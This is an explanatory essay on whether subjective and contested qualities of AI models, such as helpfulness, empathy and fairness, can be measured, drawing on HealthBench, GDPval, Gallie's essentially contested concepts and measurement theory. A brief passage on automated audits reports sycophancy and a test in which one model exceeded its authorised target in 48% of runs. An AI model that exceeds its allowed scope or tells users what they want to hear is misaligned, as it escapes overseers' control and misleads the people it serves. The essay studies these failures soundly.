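# Measuring subjective and value-laden properties of AI models

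## What makes a property of an AI model subjective, value-laden or contested?

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on a very broad range of text, images and other data and used for many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Because one model does so many jobs, no specification sheet can list how good it is, so developers, researchers and governments use evaluations, which are procedures for finding out what a model can do and how it behaves. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) lists performance, fairness, safety, robustness and cost among the aims of evaluation. Cost can be read from an invoice, but evaluators now also express fairness, helpfulness, harmfulness, empathy and good judgement as numbers. People disagree about these qualities, sometimes about whether a particular answer has them and sometimes about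 what the word means, so it is not obvious that the numbers measure anything.

### Scoring the answer to a medical worry

A panicked 28-year-old posted on a Reddit forum for medical questions. A cardiologist was checking them for aortic coarctation, a narrowing of the body's main artery, and they had read that people who go untreated in infancy live to 35 on average. They asked whether the diagnosis was likely and whether there would be reason for optimism if it was confirmed. A physician replied that the figure covers only people who never get treatment, that the poster had probably escaped the usual complications, and that an echocardiogram and other tests would settle the question. In a study published in 2023, an old version of ChatGPT answered the same post. It explained the condition, mentioned surgery, advised a thorough evaluation by a cardiologist and suggested a mental health professional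 for the anxiety, but it didn't address the life expectancy figure.

When judges decide which reply is more helpful, helpfulness is the *construct*, the abstract property that the evaluation is meant to measure. The *instrument* is everything used to produce the score: the test questions, any written criteria, the people or models that judge, and the rule that combines their answers.

The simplest way to measure such a property is to ask *raters*, people who score or compare outputs. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, took 65 questions from the forum and analysed the answers of 1,454 online raters, each of whom read one question with one reply and scored the reply from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60. The five rating questions covered the quality of the information, empathy, trust, how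 good the reply was and how much the rater would like a doctor to answer that way. None used the word "helpful", so an evaluator who wants to measure helpfulness has to decide which of these, if any, stands for it.

A *rubric* replaces the overall impression with written criteria. A hypothetical rubric gives 7 points for explaining that the figure of 35 concerns untreated patients and 5 for recommending an echocardiogram, and deducts 8 for telling the poster that nothing is wrong. The physician's reply gets 12 out of 12 and ChatGPT's gets 0. If the rubric also gives 10 points for suggesting help with the anxiety, the same two replies get 12 out of 22 for the physician and 10 out of 22 for ChatGPT.

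HealthBench, a widely used medical *benchmark* (a fixed set of test items and a scoring procedure for comparing models), works in this way, with criteria that physicians wrote and weighted from −10 to 10. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied those rubrics to the AI summaries in Google's search results. There were 41,180 criteria, about 30% of them describing content to avoid. This was too many to check by hand, so the study used a *judge model*, a language model that takes the place of a human rater. On a sample of 3,000 examples, the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another. The scores were 0.707 and 0.681 on macro-F1, an index with a maximum of 1 that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight. Judge models change quickly, and Pan and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, used the newer GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional,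 a related benchmark, as its makers recommend.

Evaluators who want to check a judge model or mark a test automatically usually need a *gold label*, a single rating for each item that they treat as correct. They usually get it by pooling several raters' answers, but physicians' answers do not always produce one. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had decided whether an answer met a criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Since 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, most of those disagreements are ties, with no majority answer. If the evaluator picks one physician's answer as the label, a model that agreed with the other physician is marked wrong.

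Two questions apply to any of these instruments. *Reliability* is how far repeated measurements under the same conditions agree. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, quote a short version, "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?", and begin with a person's height. Each reading with a ruler is the true height plus an error,

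ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings closes in on h. Heights on dating websites do not behave like that. Men and women both overstate them, men by more, and averaging more profiles only produces a steadier wrong number. The same thing happened with consequences in American healthcare, where some models picked patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. Costs are easy to record, but Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Agreement among physicians over a HealthBench criterion is likewise evidence of reliability in the first place. They could agree on every line of a rubric that left out the one thing the 28-year-old needed to hear.

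### Three difficulties that come apart

"Subjective", "value-laden" and "contested" name different difficulties, and a property can have one without the others. People often use the three terms interchangeably to mean that a property is hard to score.

A property is subjective if it depends on a person's response. For example, a reply is reassuring if readers feel reassured by it. That response can depend on more than the text, as Ruben and colleagues found when they varied what raters believed about the author. ChatGPT's replies scored 3.30 for empathy among raters who thought a chatbot had written them and 3.65 among raters who thought a physician had. Physicians' replies scored 2.33 and 2.58 under the same two beliefs. These differences are measurement error if empathy is defined as a feature of the wording, but they are a finding about empathy if it is defined as something a reader feels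 coming from someone.

Calling a reply "reassuring" doesn't judge it as good or bad, though, and few people dispute what the word means. A reply can be reassuring even if it leads the poster to skip seeing a cardiologist. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, reports that higher empathy ratings sometimes accompanied less agreement with the scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

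Harm is the clearer case of a value-laden property, meaning one whose definition includes a standard of good or bad. Suppose a reply told the poster to stop taking prescribed blood pressure tablets, and stopping would damage the heart. The advice would be harmful however the poster felt about it, and any sensible definition of harm would cover it. So a value-laden property need not be subjective, and in a case like this it isn't contested either. But calling the damage "harm" both describes it and judges it to be bad. Philosophers call words that do both *thick*. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) gives health and well-being as examples, and argues that anyone who defines or measures a thick concept builds ethical values into their choice of boundaries and method. In a rubric, the point weights make some of those values explicit. "Model A is more harmful than model B" is therefore what the philosopher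 Anna Alexandrova calls a mixed claim, an empirical claim about something whose definition rests on a value judgement.

A property is contested if people dispute which definition is right, as they do with "understanding". According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), behaviourists look for competent performance, functionalists look for the right organisation of internal states, and another camp looks for links between the model's representations and perception or action. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it understands. The word sounds slightly like praise, but none of these definitions requires a standard of good or bad or refers to how an observer feels. "Intelligence" is both contested and value-laden.

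Helpfulness seems to be subjective, value-laden and contested. It depends partly on what the reader takes from the reply, and it includes a standard, that the reader should end up better off. People can disagree about whether "better off", for a reader with a heart concern, means feeling calm tonight, knowing the accurate odds, or getting an echocardiogram promptly.

Disagreement between raters doesn't show which of these problems caused it, or whether any of them did. Borgohain and Mariathas compared cases by the kind of uncertainty that physicians had noted in the patient's question. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of the cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of those where medicine had no settled answer, but on 28.0% of those where information was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous. Some disagreement that looks like a clash of standards may therefore come from an incomplete or ambiguous question,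 though perhaps not much of it, since the kinds of uncertainty account for only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

### Essentially contested concepts

Some disputes over definitions end when somebody proposes a convention and the rest adopt it. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, thought that this could not happen for certain words. He called a concept essentially contested if its proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes" about what the proper use is. For example, people who dispute whether a picture is a work of art disagree about the proper use of the term, whereas people who dispute whether it is painted in oils agree on what would make it so. Gallie thought that respectable arguments and evidence sustain disputes over essentially contested concepts, rather than confusion or clashing interests, even though no argument can resolve them.

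Gallie's model is an imaginary championship in a game similar to skittles. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed, another on direction, others on height, swerve or spin. There are no points or official judges. "The champions" are the team that plays the game best, and each team's supporters say that their own side is the champion and try to win everyone else over to both the team and its idea of good bowling.

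Gallie draws five defining conditions from this example. The concept must be appraisive, meaning that it credits some valued achievement. The achievement must be internally complex. People must be able to describe it in rival ways by ranking its parts differently. The concept must be open, meaning that new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it in ways nobody can predict. Finally, each party must know that others contest its use of the concept and must have some grasp of their criteria.

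Gallie considers the obvious objection that these people may be using one word for several things. Perhaps one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and they would stop quarrelling if they noticed. He answers with two more conditions. All the parties must derive their use of the word from an original exemplar whose authority they accept, such as an admired early team that they all try to emulate. It must also be plausible that their competition sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement better than ending the dispute would. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, defends the whole theory by treating the exemplar as central, although other interpreters play that condition down. The exemplar condition also helps distinguish an essentially contested concept from a merely vague one, a distinction that Bowker (2026), in *When I say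 essentially contested concept*, draws for medical educators arguing over "competence" and "professionalism".

Gallie illustrates essentially contested concepts with a championship in which teams play in different styles and no points are awarded. He holds that, given the other conditions of the example, a points system would be difficult if not impossible to operate, because no general principle decides whether a team that bowls fast or one that bowls straight has done more for the game. A benchmark with a leaderboard is a points system, so if the construct it measures is essentially contested, whoever writes the scoring rule has taken a side in the dispute over what the construct means.

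Gallie argued that evidence matters in disputes over contested concepts even when it cannot settle them. In his sporting example, a fine performance by one team's fast bowlers can rationally convert a wavering supporter of another team and give that team's loyal supporters pause. He contrasted these disputes with those in science, where there are accepted general methods for deciding between rival hypotheses.

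Of the terms used in evaluations, fairness has the best claim to meeting Gallie's conditions. Jacobs and Wallach call it essentially contested, and their main example is COMPAS, a system that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker answered that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, and a system can't in general satisfy both. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another, and that a system flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't in each group. In the first group it flags 40 reoffenders and 10 others, so 80% of its flags are right. In the second it flags 16 reoffenders and 16 others, so half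 are right. The error rates are equal, but a flag doesn't mean the same probability of reoffending in both groups. More data would not resolve this conflict, and Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the dispute is about values. It also fits Gallie's remaining conditions fairly well, because the parties know each other's criteria and appeal to a shared tradition of opposing unequal treatment. Gallie's own examples of essentially contested concepts include social justice.

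Intelligence comes close to being an essentially contested concept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) finds it appraisive, complex, open and knowingly disputed, but leaves undecided whether the disputants share an exemplar. The human mind is the natural candidate. One definition of artificial general intelligence in that survey requires a system to match the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. Another is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills instead of how well it performs, and uses tasks that people find easy as the test. It is hard to say whether these definitions follow one exemplar or two.

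Helpfulness and empathy fit Gallie's account of contested concepts less well than one might expect. Both are appraisive and complex, but raters who score replies alone are not defending their use of the word against anyone else's. Ruben and colleagues note that laypeople tend to define clinical empathy by the quality of the relationship and physicians more by their own emotional experience, and that researchers have only recently begun to ask laypeople. A difference that the two groups haven't noticed is not yet a contest in Gallie's sense, though it could become one.

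Disputes about "bias" may involve the kind of confusion that Gallie wanted to exclude, in which people use one word for two different concepts. Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, while campaigners use it to mean unjust treatment, and a model can show either without the other. Using a separate word for each might resolve part of the dispute. Other terms are just unspecified. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes benchmarks that left "stereotypes" and "offensive language" undefined, and reports logical failures and conflicting interpretations as a result. Writing down a definition would at least show whether people really disagreed.

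### What rigour could mean

An evaluator can define a vague term and split a confused one into separate terms, but defining an essentially contested term can only make clear which side the evaluator has taken. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a four-level framework for turning such terms into scores, reasoning that social scientists have long measured things like democracy and ideology.

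Whether a measurement of a contested property is rigorous depends on how rigour is defined. Nguyen defines it as the disciplined use of methods and standards that serve a field's aims, such as proof in mathematics and stringent experiment in the natural sciences. He adds that "intelligence" and "understanding" do not play the same role in AI as "mass" and "charge" do in physics. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) criticises AI researchers for mostly taking rigour to mean applying mathematical, statistical and computational methods correctly. It would also require clearly stated constructs, openness about the norms and values behind the work, and conclusions that stay within the evidence. By that standard, a fairness evaluation with faultless statistics could still lack rigour if its designers had not specified which kind of fairness it measured.

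A physicist might object that saying openly what one means by helpfulness is not enough, because it does not make a score of 4 twice a score of 2 or ensure that two laboratories would get the same 4. A social scientist could reply that such agreement is easy to get if the instrument leaves out the part of helpfulness that people cared about. What would an evaluator have to show, then, before a number for the helpfulness of that reply to a frightened 28-year-old counted as a measurement? And can anyone show it when the reader's response is part of the property, its definition contains a standard of good, and competent people may never agree on that standard?

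## Why did evaluation move from answer keys to judgements of quality?

AI researchers could put that question off for decades because most of their tests came with an answer key. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* traces benchmarking to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, in which rival teams worked on the same task under the same scoring. The reasoning was that if the test conditions stay constant, any difference in score must come from the systems. ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects, both follow this pattern. Marking takes no expertise because a program compares each output with the stored answer and counts the matches.

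Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, which began as a lecture in 2014, called this *task-oriented* evaluation and wrote down its usual form as a weighted average:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system, M is the set of problems, and R is the system's result on one problem μ. E is the expected result, since results can vary between tries, and p is each problem's weight. There is little to argue about when the system is a machine that reads postcodes, where M is a pile of envelopes, R is 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a wrong one, and p is how often each sort of envelope turns up in the post.

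The formula is much harder to fill in for a system that has no particular task. For general systems, Hernández-Orallo wanted *ability-oriented* evaluation, which would test what a system can do or learn, including on problems that are new to it. He discussed adapting intelligence tests and deriving exercises from the theory of computation. For qualities such as helpfulness, though, evaluators mostly asked somebody to judge, a method he had described as usually informal and subjective, and as rare in AI apart from the Turing test and its variants.

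### How fixed tests wear out

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, is approaching saturation. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best score was 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The tools explain some of the rise. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search and code execution.

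ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, lost its difficulty faster. Players have to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%. On the foundation's standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

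Those scores are the lower of two sets and come from the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. On low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the other. GPT-6.2 Astra then became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Although a program can check every solution in this test, the score still depends heavily on what the evaluator lets the model remember.

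Saturated tests can also be replaced with harder questions that have answer keys, however. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses both responses in its index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how the January 2026 version removed three saturated tests of general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition coding, and added tests that included producing documents and spreadsheets. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a scientific reasoning test, for the same reason. In version 5.0.1 of the index, tests with a stored answer or a program that checks the result still make up 65% of the total, by the firm's published weights. The other 35% goes to tests that use a rubric or a preference between two pieces of work.

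*Contamination* is a second cause. Test makers often publish their questions, which can then end up in models' training data, so a good score may reflect memory instead of skill. Models with web access can also look up answers during the test. Some remedies keep the answer key but make it harder to access. For Claude Mythos Preview's run on Humanity's Last Exam, the testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts for signs of copying, and marked confirmed cases wrong. Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index based on private material from 20% to 40%.

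Neither saturation nor contamination explains the move to judgement by itself, although both push test makers towards longer, more realistic tasks, which less often have a single right answer. Evaluation moved to judgement because people use models for open-ended tasks, which answer keys can't accommodate. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week bring the chatbot health questions, for example to make sense of lab results or prepare for an appointment. A multiple-choice medical exam covers some of the knowledge involved, but not whether the reply asked for a missing detail or whether a frightened person could follow it. ARC Prize concedes a similar limit for its own games, which have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals and do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

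### Rubrics in place of keys

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the largest of the well-known attempts to score such replies. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The criteria fall under five headings: communication quality, instruction-following, accuracy, contextual understanding and completeness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

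Scoring begins with a conversation that ends in a user's message, to which the tested model writes the next reply. A judge model, GPT-4.1, then takes the criteria for that conversation one at a time and decides whether the reply meets each of them. If mᵢ is 1 when the reply meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, and wᵢ is the number of points that physicians attached to the criterion, then

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ ÷ (sum of the positive wᵢ).

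The physician's reply to the worried 28-year-old scored 12 out of 22 by this calculation. The benchmark result is the average score over all the conversations.

To check whether the verdicts were reliable, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from physicians on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas report OpenAI's finding that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and that the judge model agreed with physicians over the same range. They also counted disagreements themselves and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases, which implies agreement on the other 77.5%. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because 77% of all the verdicts were "met". Two physicians who each gave that verdict at random 77% of the time would agree in 0.77² + 0.23² of cases, or about 65%. The physicians' actual agreement was therefore a little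 over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

OpenAI followed it in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which covers questions clinicians ask a model at work. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it has 525 cases, each with its own rubric from physicians. About a third of the examples come from red teaming, in which doctors looked for the models' weak points, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Physicians who wrote replies with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

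Physicians get less than half the points on a rubric that physicians wrote, and the scores alone can't show why. Doctors may leave out things that they themselves, on reflection, think a reply should contain. People often make such omissions, and a checklist is a good way to expose them. Or the rubrics may reward a thoroughness that working doctors sensibly avoid when they write to a colleague. The benchmark's official score includes an adjustment for length, evidently to address a risk of this kind, since a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion.

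A separate comparison somewhat favours the first explanation. OpenAI had a panel of physicians review 3,500 responses written by models and by other physicians, and the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses above the physicians' for qualities including accuracy, communication and completeness. However, OpenAI also describes a network of more than 260 physicians who help "define what 'good' looks like", and whose feedback shapes ChatGPT's responses and becomes the criteria for measuring them. Even without contamination from leaked answers, a model that developers have fitted to one group's idea of a good reply will tend to do well on a test based on the same idea, and another group of physicians might not share it.

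### Comparing finished work

Whoever writes a rubric has to foresee what will matter in a reply. This is difficult for a slide deck or a floor plan, so an evaluator may do better to show an expert two finished pieces and ask which is better. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and a task took an expert about seven hours to complete. Reviewers checked each task at least three times.

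For 220 of the tasks, professionals in the same occupation then compared the results. Each grader saw the request, any reference files, and unlabelled deliverables from a person and a model, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour. The team collected three outputs per model for every task and gave each output to three graders, for a total of nine comparisons per model on each task. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

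Patwardhan and colleagues coded a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. They defined the agreement between two graders as one minus the gap between their scores, so a win from one grader and a tie from the other counted as half agreement. Average agreement was 71% between experts and 66% between an automated grader and the experts. Two graders who each tossed a coin between win and loss would average 50%.

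The comparison was only partly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models favoured em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. The graders also balanced different merits without stated weights. Claude Opus 4.1 came first largely because of its formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. A client who cared only about correct calculations might have ranked them the other way round. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its layouts and avoid padding, among other things, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

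A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses were, because it counts every loss equally. The team had other experts re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost. They most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that included wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. In 23% of the ratings, the experts judged the model's work to be better than the human version.

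By 2026, models had taken over the grading in GDPval-AA v2.1, the version that Artificial Analysis runs. It keeps the 220 public tasks but has a panel of judge models compare one model's work with another's. The firm turns the results into Elo ratings, which were invented for chess and, like the Bradley-Terry model behind many public preference leaderboards, convert wins and losses into positions on a scale. It fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. This costs far less than paying a professional for an hour per comparison. But the rating no longer includes a comparison with work by a competent person, which made the original figure easy to interpret. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

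Artificial Analysis also combines the two methods. Its AA-Briefcase test has 91 tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks. Judge models mark each submission against yes/no criteria. They also compare it with a rival's and decide, among other things, which is "more professionally presented".

### Automated audits of behaviour

Evaluators use rubrics and comparisons to assess how well a model does a requested task. Developers also want to know about a model's habits, such as *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Habits have no correct answer to put in a key, and they may appear only well into a conversation.

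In an automated audit, a researcher writes a short instruction, for example to play a patient who has decided that his blood pressure tablets are useless and who gets annoyed when anyone contradicts him. A language model called the auditor plays the patient and adapts to the tested model's replies. A judge model then reads the whole transcript and scores it on each trait in a list. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works like this, and its first published trial applied 111 such instructions to 14 models.

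Some behaviours are fairly easy to score in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If the target is clearly specified, a record of the model's actions should settle most cases. Sycophancy is harder to score. Suppose the model tells the annoyed patient that his doubts are understandable, and only then that he should keep taking the tablets. Readers may disagree about whether the model is being tactful or starting to give way, so whoever writes the judge model's instructions has to decide where tact ends. Checking agreement would require several people to score the same transcripts, and a large audit produces so many that people can read only a sample.

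### Why a checklist still contains judgement

The yes/no criteria in a rubric are often opinions themselves, even when there are hundreds of them and the rubric looks like an answer key. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's recurring criteria as factual, procedural or normative (about how a reply ought to be). By majority vote, 70% were normative. The classification is rough, since the share ranged from 71% to 91% depending on the model, but by every count most of the criteria require an evaluation.

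Even if all the criteria were factual, somebody would still have to choose and weight them. Hernández-Orallo points out that if one problem is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate any average of the two. Similarly, a rubric criterion worth 10 points counts as much as ten criteria worth 1 point each, and medical facts don't determine that ratio. It reflects how much a physician thinks a missed warning sign matters compared with, say, a confusing sentence. The 3.5-fold weighting of hard conversations in HealthBench Professional is a similar decision, applied to whole conversations instead of single criteria.

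The rule for combining verdicts can matter as much as the weights. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents in the Artificial Analysis index, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of them. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 33.2%. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 13 in 0.92¹³ of the tasks, or about 34%. An evaluator could truthfully report that model's score as either 92% or 34% from the same verdicts. The stricter rule is more appropriate for a contract, which a single wrong figure may ruin, than for a letter, which can still be helpful if it omits something. HealthBench results also depend on the rule. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance drops by a third when the evaluator looks at the worst case.

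Answer keys also involve judgement, because somebody chose the questions, and they contain mistakes. Artificial Analysis corrected errors and ambiguities in the key to one of its own tests in September 2026. But when a key is wrong, a critic can usually show it by working out the answer again, and everyone who follows the working will accept the correction. When evaluators moved to rubrics, comparisons and audits, they lost this way of settling disagreements but became able to score work that no key covers, such as a reply to a frightened patient or a week's work on a business plan. If two physicians disagree about whether a reply was cautious enough, each may reconsider it and reach the same conclusion as before.

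## Could a subjective quality be measured the way temperature is?

People who disagree about whether a room is warm can check a thermometer, but two physicians who disagree about whether a model's reply was cautious enough have no such instrument. Warmth was also once something people could only feel and rank, and scientists took centuries to turn it into a quantity. Whether helpfulness could also become a quantity depends on what a temperature reading has that a rating of 4 out of 5 lacks.

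### From relations to numbers

The representational theory of measurement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes as the most influential mathematical theory on the subject, begins with comparisons that need no numbers. Anyone can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or join two rods end to end and find a third that matches them. Measuring length then means giving each rod a number φ such that

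φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b, and

φ(a joined to b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

On this theory, a scale maps relations among objects to relations among numbers. Adding two lengths makes sense because it corresponds to joining two rods. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, points out that people can order minerals by hardness but cannot combine the hardness of two minerals, so sums of hardness numbers mean nothing. Helpfulness looks more like hardness than length, since nobody can join two replies of helpfulness 2 to make one of helpfulness 4.

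Besides a mapping, laboratories need to calibrate an instrument against a reference standard and correct for known disturbances, such as the slight lengthening of a metal ruler in hot weather. They also state the uncertainty, so a result looks like "20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%" rather than the bare reading on a balance's display. Finally, they check the result against other kinds of instrument. If independent instruments agree within their stated uncertainties, it is reasonable to attribute the result to the object and not to a quirk of one device.

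Some of the uncertainty in a measurement comes from vagueness in how the quantity is defined. Metrologists, who specialise in physical measurement, call this definitional uncertainty and include it in the total uncertainty. For a quality like helpfulness, it might well be the largest part.

### What an average rating assumes

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information about the objects. A carpenter who switches from inches to centimetres multiplies every length by 2.54 and loses no information, but would lose much of it by squaring the numbers for only some boards.

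| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | What the numbers carry | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different | Codes for blood groups |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Order | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Order and the relative size of differences | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | All of these, and ratios | Length, mass, kelvins |

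Celsius shows how the classification works. Converting to Fahrenheit multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, so 30 °C and 60 °C become 86 °F and 140 °F. The second number is no longer twice the first, so an object at 60 °C is not "twice as hot" as one at 30 °C. The conversion does preserve ratios between differences. A rise from 20 to 40 °C is twice a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the same two rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

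Stevens concluded that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same under such changes, a rule that *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) sets out. Averaging ratings breaks this rule if the ratings are only ordinal. Suppose three raters each score two models for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and an evaluator then recodes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, which keeps the scores in the same order.

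| Model | Original ratings | Mean | Recoded ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| B | 1, 3, 4 | 2.67 | 1, 3, 7 | 3.67 |

Model A has the higher average with the original numbers, and model B has the higher average with the recoded ones. If the ratings convey only order, neither set of numbers is more correct, so the averages don't show which model is more helpful. Rizza (2025) makes this point in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*: anyone can manipulate an average of ordinal data by stretching or shrinking the gaps between the numbers. Researchers still often average such data. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, mentions happiness and depression scores, which people average to judge social policies and antidepressants. The empathy scores in the study by Ruben and colleagues are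 also averages of this kind.

In the example, B overtakes A if the step from 3 to 4 is bigger than the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 combined, so averaging the scores assumes that it isn't. If a 1 means that the reply could injure the patient and a 4 means that it was a bit better than adequate, most physicians would probably agree with this assumption, and A should win. But the assumption is a judgement about medicine, and an evaluator who simply averages the numbers makes it without noticing.

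Some comparisons come out the same however the scale is spaced. If, at every point on the scale, the share of A's ratings that reach that point is at least as large as the share of B's, then A's average will be at least as high as B's under any spacing that keeps the ratings in the same order. The example fails this condition because one of B's ratings reaches 4 and none of A's do. Readers can't check the condition from averages alone, but they can if the evaluator publishes the full distribution of ratings.

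An evaluator may also know something about the gaps without knowing their sizes. Suppose no step up the scale is larger than the step below it. This excludes the recoding above, in which the step from 3 to 4 is four times the step from 2 to 3. A has the higher mean under every remaining recoding. Larroulet Philippi has argued in earlier work for allowing scales like this, which fall between ordinal and interval and depend on researchers' beliefs about the gaps. Rizza replies that measurement theory never prohibited such scales, but that researchers have to state their beliefs as a mathematical model before relying on them.

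### How temperature became a quantity

The makers of early thermometers faced what philosophers call the *problem of coordination*. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, explains the problem. Scientists couldn't observe temperature directly, so they inferred it from something they could observe, such as the height of a column of liquid. The inference needs a law that connects height with temperature. But to test that law, they would have needed to know the temperatures, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

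The problem mattered in practice because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. Suppose a maker marks each thermometer 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, and divides the space between into equal degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

One response was to stop asking which measure was right. The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that a concept means only the operations people use to measure it, so length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing light pulses are strictly two concepts. An evaluator who took this view would say that HealthBench measures HealthBench-helpfulness and a panel of patients measures panel-helpfulness, and would have no reason to worry if the results diverged. The physicist Ernst Mach thought there was no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people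 chose one as the standard. Tal objects that this makes the choice look arbitrary and sudden, when scientists based it on detailed experiments and improved their standards gradually.

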